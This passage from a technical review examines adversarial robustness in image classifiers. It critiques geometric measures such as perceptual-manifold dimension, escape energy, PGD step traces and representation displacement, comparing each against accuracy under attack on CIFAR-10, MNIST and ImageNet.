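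The proof links the average distance to the share of the inner sphere that the network misclassifies:

1. Of all error regions that cover a given share of a sphere, the one with the greatest average distance from the other points is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off.
2. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere nearly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. Almost the whole sphere therefore lies in a thin band around its equator.
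3. To cover even a small share of the sphere, a cap has to reach down almost to that band. Its edge lies at a height of z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the cap's share.

A typical point is near the equator, so it has to move a distance of about z/√n to reach the cap. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture. Improving accuracy increases this distance very slowly. Doubling it from 0.10 would require the error rate to fall from 1% to about two in a million.

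The bound holds for any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and found distances near the maximum the bound allows wherever they could measure the error rate.

The theorem does not apply to a network with no errors, and such a network is possible on this dataset. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly when trained on unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary cut into one of the spheres along more than half of the 500 axes.

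The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs because they aren't spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had its nearest errors at an average distance of 1.3. A small error rate therefore doesn't force errors to be close to the digits in MNIST, and the network's fragility must have some other cause.

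### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube of all possible pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. It applies to any classifier and to any class that receives at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density that the class's pictures reach anywhere, compared with an even spread over the cube. A random picture from the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

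1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the pictures were spread evenly, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the probability would be 99.97%. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so this would also hold for an ImageNet-sized picture, where a change of length 1 is invisible.

The key assumption is that U is not too large. If CIFAR-10 pictures were spread evenly over the region where each of their 3,072 values is in the lower 90% of its range, U would be (1/0.9)³⁰⁷², which is more than 10¹⁴⁰. The formula would then give no guarantee for ε below about 7.1, whereas the usual L2 limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Real pictures are much more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' measurements of real classes are also evidence against the assumption. If the pictures of a class lie on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite.

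Shafahi and colleagues also argue that high dimension alone does not make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible L2 robustness grows in proportion to the L2 length of the pictures. Networks trained ordinarily on the larger digits were far easier to attack, but with adversarial training, doubling the width of the digits doubled the size of the perturbation needed, consistent with the proof. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

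"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" concludes that its title question is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure. Its theorem does not apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know", although an attacker could then alter images so that they fall into that category.

### The perceptual manifold

Both theorems depend on how the data are spread out, whereas Salvatore and colleagues study the spread of the network's own regions. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class a probability above a threshold (0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet). They hypothesize that this set extends in far more directions than the set of pictures people would accept as members of the class. Any picture would then lie close to the region of every class, which would explain adversarial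 examples.

Nobody can list all the inputs in such a region, so they sample it by gradient ascent:

1. Start with a picture in which every pixel value is random, drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the target class's probability, and move the picture a small step along it.
3. Clip all pixel values to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability passes the threshold.

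They collect up to a million end points for a class and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud.

#### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio (PR) is a soft count of the directions in which the samples vary. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the samples along a set of perpendicular axes:

PR = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If four axes each have a variance of 1, the PR is 4² / 4 = 4. If the variances are 4, 1, 1 and 0, the PR is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2, because one axis accounts for most of the variation. An extra axis with a very small variance would add a full dimension to a strict count, but it barely changes the PR, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

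The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN) estimates dimension at much smaller scales. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds m is m⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high 2NN values as lower bounds.

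#### What they measured

The gap between networks and photographs is enormous:

| Samples | Total dimensions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Class regions of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Class regions of an undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
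| Class regions of an undefended ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a picture matches a text, gave a similar result. It has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and compared the samples with real photographs of the same subjects. The region for a prompt of random letters had about as many dimensions as the regions for real descriptions, and the samples for every prompt looked like noise.

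The CIFAR-10 comparison covered 18 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. The estimated dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but not evenly. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had PRs between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the PRs for horse, dog and deer were only 140, 133 and 80, and some samples for these classes looked like the animals.

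The ImageNet comparison used nine classes and 13 networks that were at least 70% accurate on unaltered images. The PR again fell as robust accuracy rose, and samples from the most robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until the dimension of their regions matches that of human perception.

### Dimension and size

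To explain why a region's dimension should affect its distance from a picture, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared L2 distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d) / 6 + (max(0, √(d/6) − R))²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The picture and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, so they differ by a mean square of 1/6 in each of these directions. The second term covers the remaining directions and disappears once R reaches √(d/6).

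The formula gives very different results for small and large ellipsoids. For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, the squared distances are:

| Dimension of the region | Tiny region (R near 0) | Region as spread out as uniform noise (R = √(d/12)) | Large region (R = √(d/6)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 512 | 509 | 509 |
| 250 | 512 | 474 | 470 |
| 3,060 | 512 | 46 | 2 |

High dimension brings a region close to everything only if the region is also large, and the PR doesn't measure size. If every sample moved a thousand times closer to the average, all the variances would shrink by the same factor and the PR would stay the same.

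A region with a high PR can still have a small volume. The regions of different classes can't overlap, because no input gives two classes a probability of 0.8 each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each region fills at most 0.1% of the space on average, even if its PR is 130,000. The claim that a region fills the space can therefore only mean that it lies close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues' caps also lie close to most points, and they fill a much smaller share of the space.

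Strictly speaking, all of these regions have the full number of dimensions. If a network, fragile or robust, gives a picture a probability of 0.95, a small enough change to any of its 3,072 values leaves the probability above 0.9. The estimates therefore describe how a particular set of samples is spread out, and they depend heavily on how the samples were collected.

### Samples that start as noise

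In fragile networks, gradient ascent hardly changes the image. Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance between the starting noise and the end point falls toward zero as the estimated dimension rises. Samples from an undefended network are therefore almost identical to the starting noise, and their dimension should be close to that of pure noise.

The reported figures closely match this explanation. With N samples in D dimensions, the estimated PR of pure noise is about D × N / (D + N). This is below D because, as Chun and colleagues explain, the usual estimate is too low when samples are limited. For a million samples, the formula gives 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 on ImageNet, compared with the reported figures of about 3,060 and over 130,000.

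Other details in the paper are also consistent with the samples being mostly starting noise. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction, and the variances for undefended CIFAR-10 networks cluster tightly around 0.1. The samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. If every prompt's samples are mostly starting noise, CLIP's result for random letters is unsurprising too.

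The starting point may also create much of the link between dimension and distance. Suppose the search adds a displacement to each noise picture, and that the displacements vary equally along the same 100 directions in every network. If their average squared length is 1, the PR of the end points is 3,071. If it is 300, the PR falls to 318, because the variation along those 100 directions now outweighs the noise. The two networks differ only in how far the search had to travel, yet one seems to have nearly ten times as many dimensions as the other. (The example ignores clipping.)

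Salvatore and colleagues checked whether distances measured from noise predict distances measured from photographs. For the "truck" region, the two were strongly correlated across networks, and photographs were slightly closer to the region. This supports the distance results, but they didn't re-estimate the dimension from the samples that started as photographs. In fragile networks, a photograph also barely has to change to reach the region, so the end points should be about as low-dimensional as the photographs. By this measure, an undefended network would then look well aligned with human perception.

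In an informal online reply, a critic started instead from pictures of a single uniform colour and got dimension estimates of about 3 for the PR and 13 for 2NN. A uniform colour has only three values that can vary, so these low estimates again reflect the starting pictures and, like the high ones, don't give the region's true dimension.

This objection does not undermine the important finding that a tiny change makes an undefended network confidently classify almost any noise image as a truck, while the same change affects a robust network much less. That finding concerns pixel distance, however, and the dimension estimate adds little to it.

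#### Confidence and the threshold

Even the distance to a perceptual manifold differs from the minimal perturbation. This distance is about 24 in L2 for the lowest-dimensional regions, which belong to the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. But L-infinity changes of 8/255, whose L2 length is at most 1.7, make these networks misclassify more than a quarter of the test images. The gap is so large partly because a misclassification only requires some wrong class to score highest, whereas the search has to reach 0.9 for one chosen class.

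A fixed threshold is also stricter for some networks than for others. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust ImageNet networks typically give a correctly classified photograph a probability of 60% to 70%, while undefended ones often give 85% or more. A threshold of 0.8 therefore includes many ordinary photographs for an undefended network and excludes most of them for a robust one. Dividing all of a network's logits by two would shrink its perceptual manifolds but leave its predictions, and therefore its robust accuracy, unchanged. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would make the comparison fairer.

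### What people would recognise

Salvatore and colleagues base their estimate for human perception, about 20 dimensions, on photographs in existing datasets. This estimate is too low because people also recognise many pictures that are not ordinary photographs, including drawings, negatives and photographs covered in noise.

The size of the underestimate depends on the pictures and on the estimator. Adding enough noise to double the total variance of ImageNet photographs with a PR of 20 raises their PR to about 80. The squared sum in the PR's numerator quadruples, while the denominator hardly changes because the noise is spread over so many directions. The 2NN method is much more sensitive to noise, since even faint noise determines which samples are nearest neighbours. Chun and colleagues found that it greatly overestimates the dimension of noisy data. The online critic raised both estimates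 to about 250 for recognisable pictures, roughly the PR of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks.

None of these figures is close to 130,000. But the comparison starts from clean photographs for people and from pure noise for networks. A fairer test would start from noise for both and add only enough of a cat for the person or network to recognise it. The resulting pictures would be mostly noise for people too, though people would surely need a more visible cat than an undefended network does.

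### Does robustness require low dimension?

Robustness doesn't generally require a network to assign small regions to its classes. Suppose a network sorts pictures into "dark" and "light" by their average brightness, with a cut-off at 0.5. The region for "dark" is half the input cube and extends in practically every direction, yet a picture with an average brightness of 0.2 keeps its label under any L-infinity change smaller than 0.3, about 19 times the usual ImageNet budget. People would also call most of that region dark, so the example doesn't refute the narrower claim that a network's regions should match those of human perception. Photographs of dark scenes would also give a misleading picture of the region's size, because they vary in far fewer ways than dark pictures in general.

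For object recognition, the evidence is a correlation across 18 existing networks. Salvatore and colleagues stress that none of them was trained to have low-dimensional regions, which makes the trend more striking. It also means that robust accuracy and estimated dimension could have a common cause. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs respond more slowly to pixel changes. The slower response raises robust accuracy and makes the search from noise travel further, which lowers the estimated dimension.

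Fort and Ganguli also worked on an earlier study that points in the opposite direction. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) estimated the dimension of the same kind of region without a cloud of samples, relying on how flat subspaces intersect. Two flat subspaces are likely to meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line and a random plane almost always meet, but two random lines almost never do.

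One way to estimate the effective dimension of the region a network assigns to a class is to choose a random flat subspace with d dimensions that passes through a training image, then search only within that subspace for an input the network assigns to the class. The estimate is the number of input dimensions minus the smallest d at which the search typically reaches a class probability of 50%. If 40 dimensions are enough on CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions, the region's effective dimension is 3,072 − 40 = 3,032.

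Fort and colleagues found that for a well-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000. This is better evidence than the PR that an undefended network's regions are extensive, because the search started from photographs and other starting points made no difference. The effective dimension also partly reflects size, since it counts the directions in which the region is wide relative to its distance from the starting picture.

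Across networks, however, more accurate models and those more robust to corrupted images had higher-dimensional regions. This finding doesn't directly contradict the 2026 results, because resistance to corruption such as noise or blur is different from resistance to attacks, and the two papers define dimension differently. But it makes it hard to treat low dimension as a general sign of a robust network.

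To test whether low-dimensional class regions make a network robust, researchers could train a network to have such regions without showing it any adversarial examples, then measure its accuracy under AutoAttack. If the low dimension causes robustness, accuracy should be well above that of an ordinary network.

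## Where geometric measures and accuracy under attack disagree

Accuracy under attack depends both on whether an error lies within the perturbation budget and on whether the attack finds it. Suppose two networks each have 60% accuracy under PGD. In the first, the images still classified correctly have no errors within the budget. In the second, every such image has an error within the budget that PGD missed. A perfect attack would leave the first network at 60% accuracy and reduce the second to zero.

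For a given norm and budget, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error determines whether an error exists within the budget. A geometric measure can therefore add information only by describing how hard errors are to find, or by estimating that size when attacks and certificates estimate it poorly.

### Existence and discovery

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished a network's true risk under the worst allowed input changes from its error rate under a particular attack. They warned that a defence can lower the error rate under that attack without lowering the true risk, and called this obscurity to an adversary. They showed that this happens in practice by using gradient-free optimisation to attack several recent defences, which cut their accuracy to nearly zero.

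An attack that works well on one network may do badly on another. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) ranks 576 attacks on undefended and robust networks. In one MNIST comparison, based on L2 distance and ignoring computing time, the ten best attacks on the undefended network had a median rank of 445 on the robust one. An evaluator who chose attacks by their success on undefended networks could badly overestimate the robustness of a defended one.

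One can also prove that errors exist without running an attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) starts from a network's error rate on pictures with added Gaussian noise. If that rate is above zero, small adversarial changes to the noisy pictures must exist, for much the same reason as in Gilmer and colleagues' proof for spheres. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy versions of a picture lie within an L2 distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, of an error, while the noise itself has an L2 length of about 39 on an ImageNet picture. The proof does not locate the errors, and it covers the noisy pictures rather than the original.

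### Huang's theory of escape

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a general theory around this distinction. It treats an attack as an escape from the region where the network keeps the correct label. The escape energy of a picture is the smallest change that takes it to the edge of that region:

φ(x) = the smallest value of p(x, z), over all permitted paths from x that first meet the boundary at z

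Here p measures the size of the change and can be an Lp norm, a perceptual distance or another cost. The permitted paths are those the chosen attack mechanism can take.

The next step in the theory is to find the share of the data with an escape energy within each budget. The invented network A from the comparison of budgets labelled eight pictures correctly, with distances of 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 9 in units of 1/255. At a budget of 5/255, three of the eight (37.5%) are vulnerable, and at 6/255, five are (62.5%). A plot of this share against the budget is the robustness-perturbation curve turned upside down, except for pictures that the network mislabels before any attack.

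Huang adds a law for how quickly the share grows. Raising the budget by a small amount t makes a further share of the data vulnerable, roughly in proportion to t^γ, where

γ = (m − d) / β

The data lie on an m-dimensional surface. At a point on it, d is the number of independent directions in which the escape energy stays level to first order, and β describes how it rises in the other directions. Ordinarily, the energy rises steadily in one direction and is level in the rest, so γ is 1 and doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable share. With γ = 2, doubling t would quadruple it. If γ were below 1, the curve would be infinitely steep at that budget, which can happen only at exceptional budgets because the vulnerable share never falls and never exceeds 100%. The law is a possible explanation for the curve's slope, but an evaluator who has measured the whole curve already knows the slope.

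#### Access to an escape

An attack has no access to the escape energy, so it follows whatever information it has, such as the gradient of the loss or the answers to its queries, and this may point in a poor direction. Huang therefore measures how much of the remaining escape energy the attack removes per unit of movement. This rate is the steepness of the remaining energy times the cosine of the angle between the attack's direction and the direction of steepest descent.

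A similar cosine relates ACTS to DeepFool's first step, but it uses the gradients at the original image, whereas Huang applies the cosine along the attack's whole path. Huang interprets gradient masking as a severe mismatch between the two directions, in which errors are still close to the image but the gradients lead the attack elsewhere.

Huang describes the theory's scope as structural, reports no experiments, and gives no method for computing the steepness or the angle on a real network. The theory also separates the existence of adversarial examples from their discovery less cleanly than it seems to. If the attack mechanism permits every path, the escape energy is the minimal perturbation and concerns existence, but if it permits only the paths that PGD takes, the escape energy depends on what PGD can find. The theory also assumes that some permitted path reaches the boundary from every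 picture. An attack that stalls on a flat gradient never reaches the boundary, so the theory doesn't cover the most obvious case of gradient masking.

### Following PGD step by step

Two small experiments compare geometric measures with accuracy directly. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The three networks had the same small convolutional architecture. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule measured their robust accuracy on 10,000 test pictures with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts:

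| Training | Unaltered pictures | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For the step-by-step records, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network from a single random start and computed the loss after each step, the gradient alignment and the steps-to-failure. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by 90 degrees. Steps-to-failure is the number of steps until the network first misclassified the picture.

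The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves. Their mean losses after the last step were 0.388 and 0.440, and the areas under the curves differed by about 14%. But their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%, and Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is.

But the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, while those accuracies come from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks have similar robust accuracies, 73.0% and 75.3%, so their loss curves should be similar too. The curves would probably differ at 0.2. Attacks at that budget succeed on about 90% of the pictures that the network trained at 0.1 otherwise classifies correctly. A misclassified picture has a probability of at most 50% for its correct class, and therefore a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so that network's mean final loss should be at least about 0.6. Durgule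 also recorded attacks at 0.2 but presents only the results for 0.1.

Gradient alignment differed between the two networks, although Durgule calls the patterns similar in the paper's abstract. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 had less stable gradients but was more accurate under attack, so Durgule reasonably concludes that high alignment isn't necessary for robustness.

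Alternatively, PGD may have missed errors in the network trained at 0.2, because gradients that turn sharply from one step to the next are hard for it to follow. In that case, the network would be less robust than its 68.2% accuracy suggests, and the alignment would be a sign of that weakness. AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack could have tested this, but Durgule leaves the former to future work and did not run the latter.

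#### What steps-to-failure measures

Durgule found that steps-to-failure separated the networks most clearly. The undefended network nearly always failed after one step, the network trained at 0.1 failed after varying numbers of steps, and the network trained at 0.2 withstood all 20 steps on many pictures.

The difference between the two defended networks is hard to reconcile with their accuracies. At a budget of 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified pictures on one network and 89% on the other were still classified correctly after PGD, even with three random starts. Both distributions should therefore consist mostly of pictures that never cross the boundary, unless many cross it during the attack and cross back before the end. Durgule shows the distributions only as a graph, without the counts that could settle this.

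Steps-to-failure also has a built-in advantage in this comparison. The share of pictures still classified correctly after every step is essentially accuracy under that attack, so a measure that includes it will separate networks whose accuracies differ. The measure adds only the timing of the failures, and adding up the failures over the steps gives the curve of accuracy against attack steps that Dong and colleagues had already plotted.

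The timing of a failure depends partly on the picture's distance from the decision boundary and partly on how hard the search is. Each PGD step moved a pixel value by a quarter of the budget, so eight steps were enough to cross the whole permitted range. A picture that fails after two steps may be close to the boundary. When a picture fails after 15, the attack has usually changed direction, because steady movement would have reached the limit of the range within eight steps. Halving the step size would increase the step counts for early failures without any change to the network, so comparisons between networks need the same step size, budget and kind of start.

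### Movement inside a network

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* reports the sharper conflict, using 48 small, fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training, with three random seeds for each combination of three attacks and five budgets.

All three attacks took one step. One was FGSM, and the other two scaled the gradient g differently:

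- The L2 attack used ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which gives the whole change a length of ε.
- The L-infinity attack used ε · g / ‖g‖∞, which changes the value with the largest gradient by ε and every other value by proportionally less.

The researchers then compared the activations of the last hidden layer, 64 numbers per picture, before and after an attack. For their main results they first compressed the activations to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method that tries to keep similar pictures close together. They computed three measures from these coordinates:

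1. Normalised displacement is the average distance between a picture's position before and after the attack, divided by the median distance between two unaltered pictures. If the average move is 3 and the median distance is 30, the displacement is 0.1.
2. Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked pictures that still have their own unaltered version among the ten nearest unaltered pictures.
3. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets of positions as wholes. A similarity function gives 1 for identical positions and falls toward 0 with distance. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the unaltered set, plus the average within the attacked set, minus twice the average between the sets. With averages of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37, it is 0.40 + 0.38 − 0.74 = 0.04.

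MMD compares the set of original pictures with the set of attacked ones, without tracking which attacked picture came from which original. If an attack made every 3 look like an 8 to the network and every 8 look like a 3, the two sets could still match perfectly, and the MMD would be zero. Displacement and neighbour recovery would detect the exchange.

#### The reported reversal

When each network was tested at a budget of 16/255 under the attack used to train it, the L-infinity-trained networks lost 8.9 percentage points of accuracy, the FGSM-trained networks 18.6 and the L2-trained networks 22.0. By this test, L-infinity training worked best. But of the three defended groups, the L-infinity-trained networks also had the largest displacement (0.153 on average over all three attacks) and the lowest neighbour recovery (55%). The researchers present this as a case in which accuracy and geometry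 rank the same defences in opposite ways.

The attacks were far from equally strong, however. FGSM and the L-infinity attack had the same nominal budget, but the L-infinity attack used it fully on only one or a few pixel values. Once every network faces the same attack, the ranking by accuracy changes:

| Loss of accuracy at 16/255 (L2 budget 1), in points | FGSM | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
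|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| Trained with FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| Trained with the L2 attack | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained with the L-infinity attack | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| Average L2 length of the change | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

Under each shared attack, the L-infinity-trained networks lose more accuracy than the other defended networks, as expected from their displacement. The same holds at 8/255 and 32/255. The reversal comes from comparing accuracy under each network's own attack with displacement averaged over all three attacks. When displacement is also measured under each network's own attack, it too favours L-infinity training. At 32/255 it was 0.133 for the L-infinity-trained networks and 0.206 for the FGSM-trained ones.

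The researchers attribute the disagreement to the choice of attack and suggest matching attacks by the size of the change they actually make. They count testing every network under every attack as an advantage of geometric measures, but their own results show that an evaluator can do the same with accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scoring each defence only under the attack it was trained on, but weak evidence that displacement detects something accuracy misses.

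#### Movement without errors, and errors without movement

A network's last layer turns the hidden activations into class scores, so a change in the activations causes an error only if it changes which class scores highest. Suppose the last layer uses only the first of two coordinates and switches labels at zero. Moving an image's activations from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) changes its label, but moving them to (0.1, 5) instead, 25 times as far, does not.

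Neighbour recovery can be high even when accuracy under attack is low. In the experiment, accuracy of the undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255 was only 30%, but about 87% of the attacked pictures still had their unaltered version among their ten nearest neighbours in the original 64 activations. After M-PHATE compressed the activations to three coordinates, recovery fell to 25%. A low value in three coordinates may therefore reflect M-PHATE as much as the network.

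Other representation measures have predicted accuracy better. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) scores 12 ImageNet networks by how cleanly their internal features form clusters that match the classes. At moderate attack budgets, this score explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under DeepFool and 44% under FGSM. The relationship weakened at large budgets, where every network did badly. The sample is small, but this test at least compares the measure with errors across different architectures.

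### Judging a measure

A useful measure should predict errors under attacks that were not used to compute it. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a suitable procedure for a related problem, predicting which networks will perform well on distorted CIFAR-10 images. It first correlates each measure with performance on those images, then checks whether the measure correctly predicts the direction of change in performance when one training setting changes. Finally, it uses the measure to choose a network before anyone sees the results on the distorted images. For adversarial robustness, an evaluator could compute a measure from PGD, use it to choose the better of two networks, and only then run Square Attack or CW on both.

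The middle step matters because a measure can predict well on average and still fail completely in some settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tests 24 measures meant to predict how well networks perform on new data. Some were right in most settings but predicted the wrong direction for every random seed in at least one setting. A test with three networks, like Durgule's, can't detect this, and a measure unrelated to robustness would rank three networks correctly by chance one time in six.

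The prediction also has to hold at more than one budget. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlates scores on 106 benchmarks with robust accuracy at three budgets, and some correlations change considerably between budgets. (With 318 correlations, about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance.) Results at larger budgets could also settle the conflict between VGG16's average ACTS and its accuracy.

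A measure should also resist gradient masking. One check is to put Goodfellow's staircase function, which barely changes the predictions, in front of a network and see whether the measure stays the same. All the measures in the two experiments would fail this check if they relied on the network's own gradients. The loss curve would be flat, the attack would succeed on few pictures, and the hidden activations would move very little. Computing displacement from pictures altered with a gradient-free attack or another network's gradients partly avoids the problem.

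The hardest requirement for a measure is to add information beyond the distance to the decision boundary. Many measures will correlate with robust accuracy because they track that distance, which could be estimated directly instead. A fair test needs pairs of pictures with nearly equal minimal perturbations, as estimated by a strong pool of attacks. The evaluator would then run a weaker or more restricted attack and check whether the measure predicts which picture in each pair fails. Being right for 50 of 100 pairs would be no better than guessing, but 80 would be strong evidence that the measure captures how easy an error is to find. Neither Durgule's experiment nor the study of internal representations controls for distance in this way.

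## What ImageNet-scale models show

Durgule's experiment and the study of internal representations both used 28 × 28 greyscale images. An ImageNet image has 192 times as many values, and ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. Researchers also use different perturbation budgets for ImageNet. Each of these differences can change a robustness score, so a result from small images may not hold for large ones.

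### From small pictures to large ones

The usual budgets, as *Adversarial Frontiers* lists them, don't grow consistently with the size of the picture. The third column of the table converts each CIFAR-10 budget to ImageNet size with the scaling rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues:

| Norm | Usual CIFAR-10 budget | Same change per value at ImageNet size | Usual ImageNet budget |
|---|---|---|---|
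| L1 | 12 | 588 | 40 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

The perturbation per pixel value on ImageNet is about the same size as on CIFAR-10 in L2, half as large in L-infinity and a fifteenth as large in L1, so robust accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

The number of classes seems to affect robustness even when the images stay the same size. According to RobustBench's PyPI page, adversarially trained versions of XCiT-L12, a vision transformer, keep 57.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 but only 35.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. The perturbation budget is the same for both. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, which may explain part of the drop.

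An attack also has more wrong classes to search on ImageNet. AutoAttack targets nine classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. This may be one reason why AutoAttack falls further short of the strongest known attacks on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the results of *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack's L2 curves achieve on average 98.5% of the best possible reduction for the CIFAR-10 networks and 96.4% for the ImageNet networks. For L-infinity, the averages are 99.5% and 99.0%.

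A network design that does well on small images may lose its advantage on large ones. RaWideResNet beats XCiT-L12 by 13.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a network from the same paper as RaWideResNet and XCiT-L12 both score 49.6%, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The networks differ in both training data and design, so the comparison doesn't show which one accounts for the lost advantage.

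Evidence from ImageNet is limited because training robust networks takes so much computation. Training one mid-sized robust transformer on ImageNet takes about three weeks on eight GPUs, or one week if it starts from an ordinary trained network. *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust networks on RobustBench's L-infinity list for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. Many evaluations also use only 1,000 ImageNet images, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about three percentage points.

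### Eighteen undefended networks

In the first large comparison on ImageNet, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 networks, all undefended, from seven families, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). They drew 1,000 validation pictures and left out those that a network already mislabelled. For the rest, they searched for the smallest change that produced a randomly chosen wrong label. They used iterative FGSM for L-infinity, CW for L2, and a third attack that favours small L1 changes. They also computed CLEVER scores for 100 of the pictures.

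More accurate networks tended to need smaller changes. For L-infinity, Su and colleagues fitted the line

distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error)

where the error is the share of unaltered pictures that the network mislabels. AlexNet's error of 43.1% gives a distance of 0.038, and NASNet's 17.3% gives 0.011. Halving the error lowers the distance by 0.02. The L2 distances and the CLEVER scores fell in the same way but at different rates. Between AlexNet and NASNet, the fitted L-infinity distance falls by 70%, the L2 distance by about 85% and the CLEVER score by about half.

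Su and colleagues concluded that there is a clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness. However, they fitted the lines to only the six networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other network beat on both accuracy and distance. Among such networks, a more accurate one must have a smaller distance, since otherwise it would beat the less accurate one on both. Choosing these networks therefore guaranteed that the lines would slope downward, so only their steepness and straightness are real findings.

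The line also can't continue far beyond the data, because a correctly labelled picture always needs some change before its label switches. The line reaches a distance of zero at an accuracy of about 88%. The L2 line reaches zero at about 85%, and undefended networks have since passed 86%.

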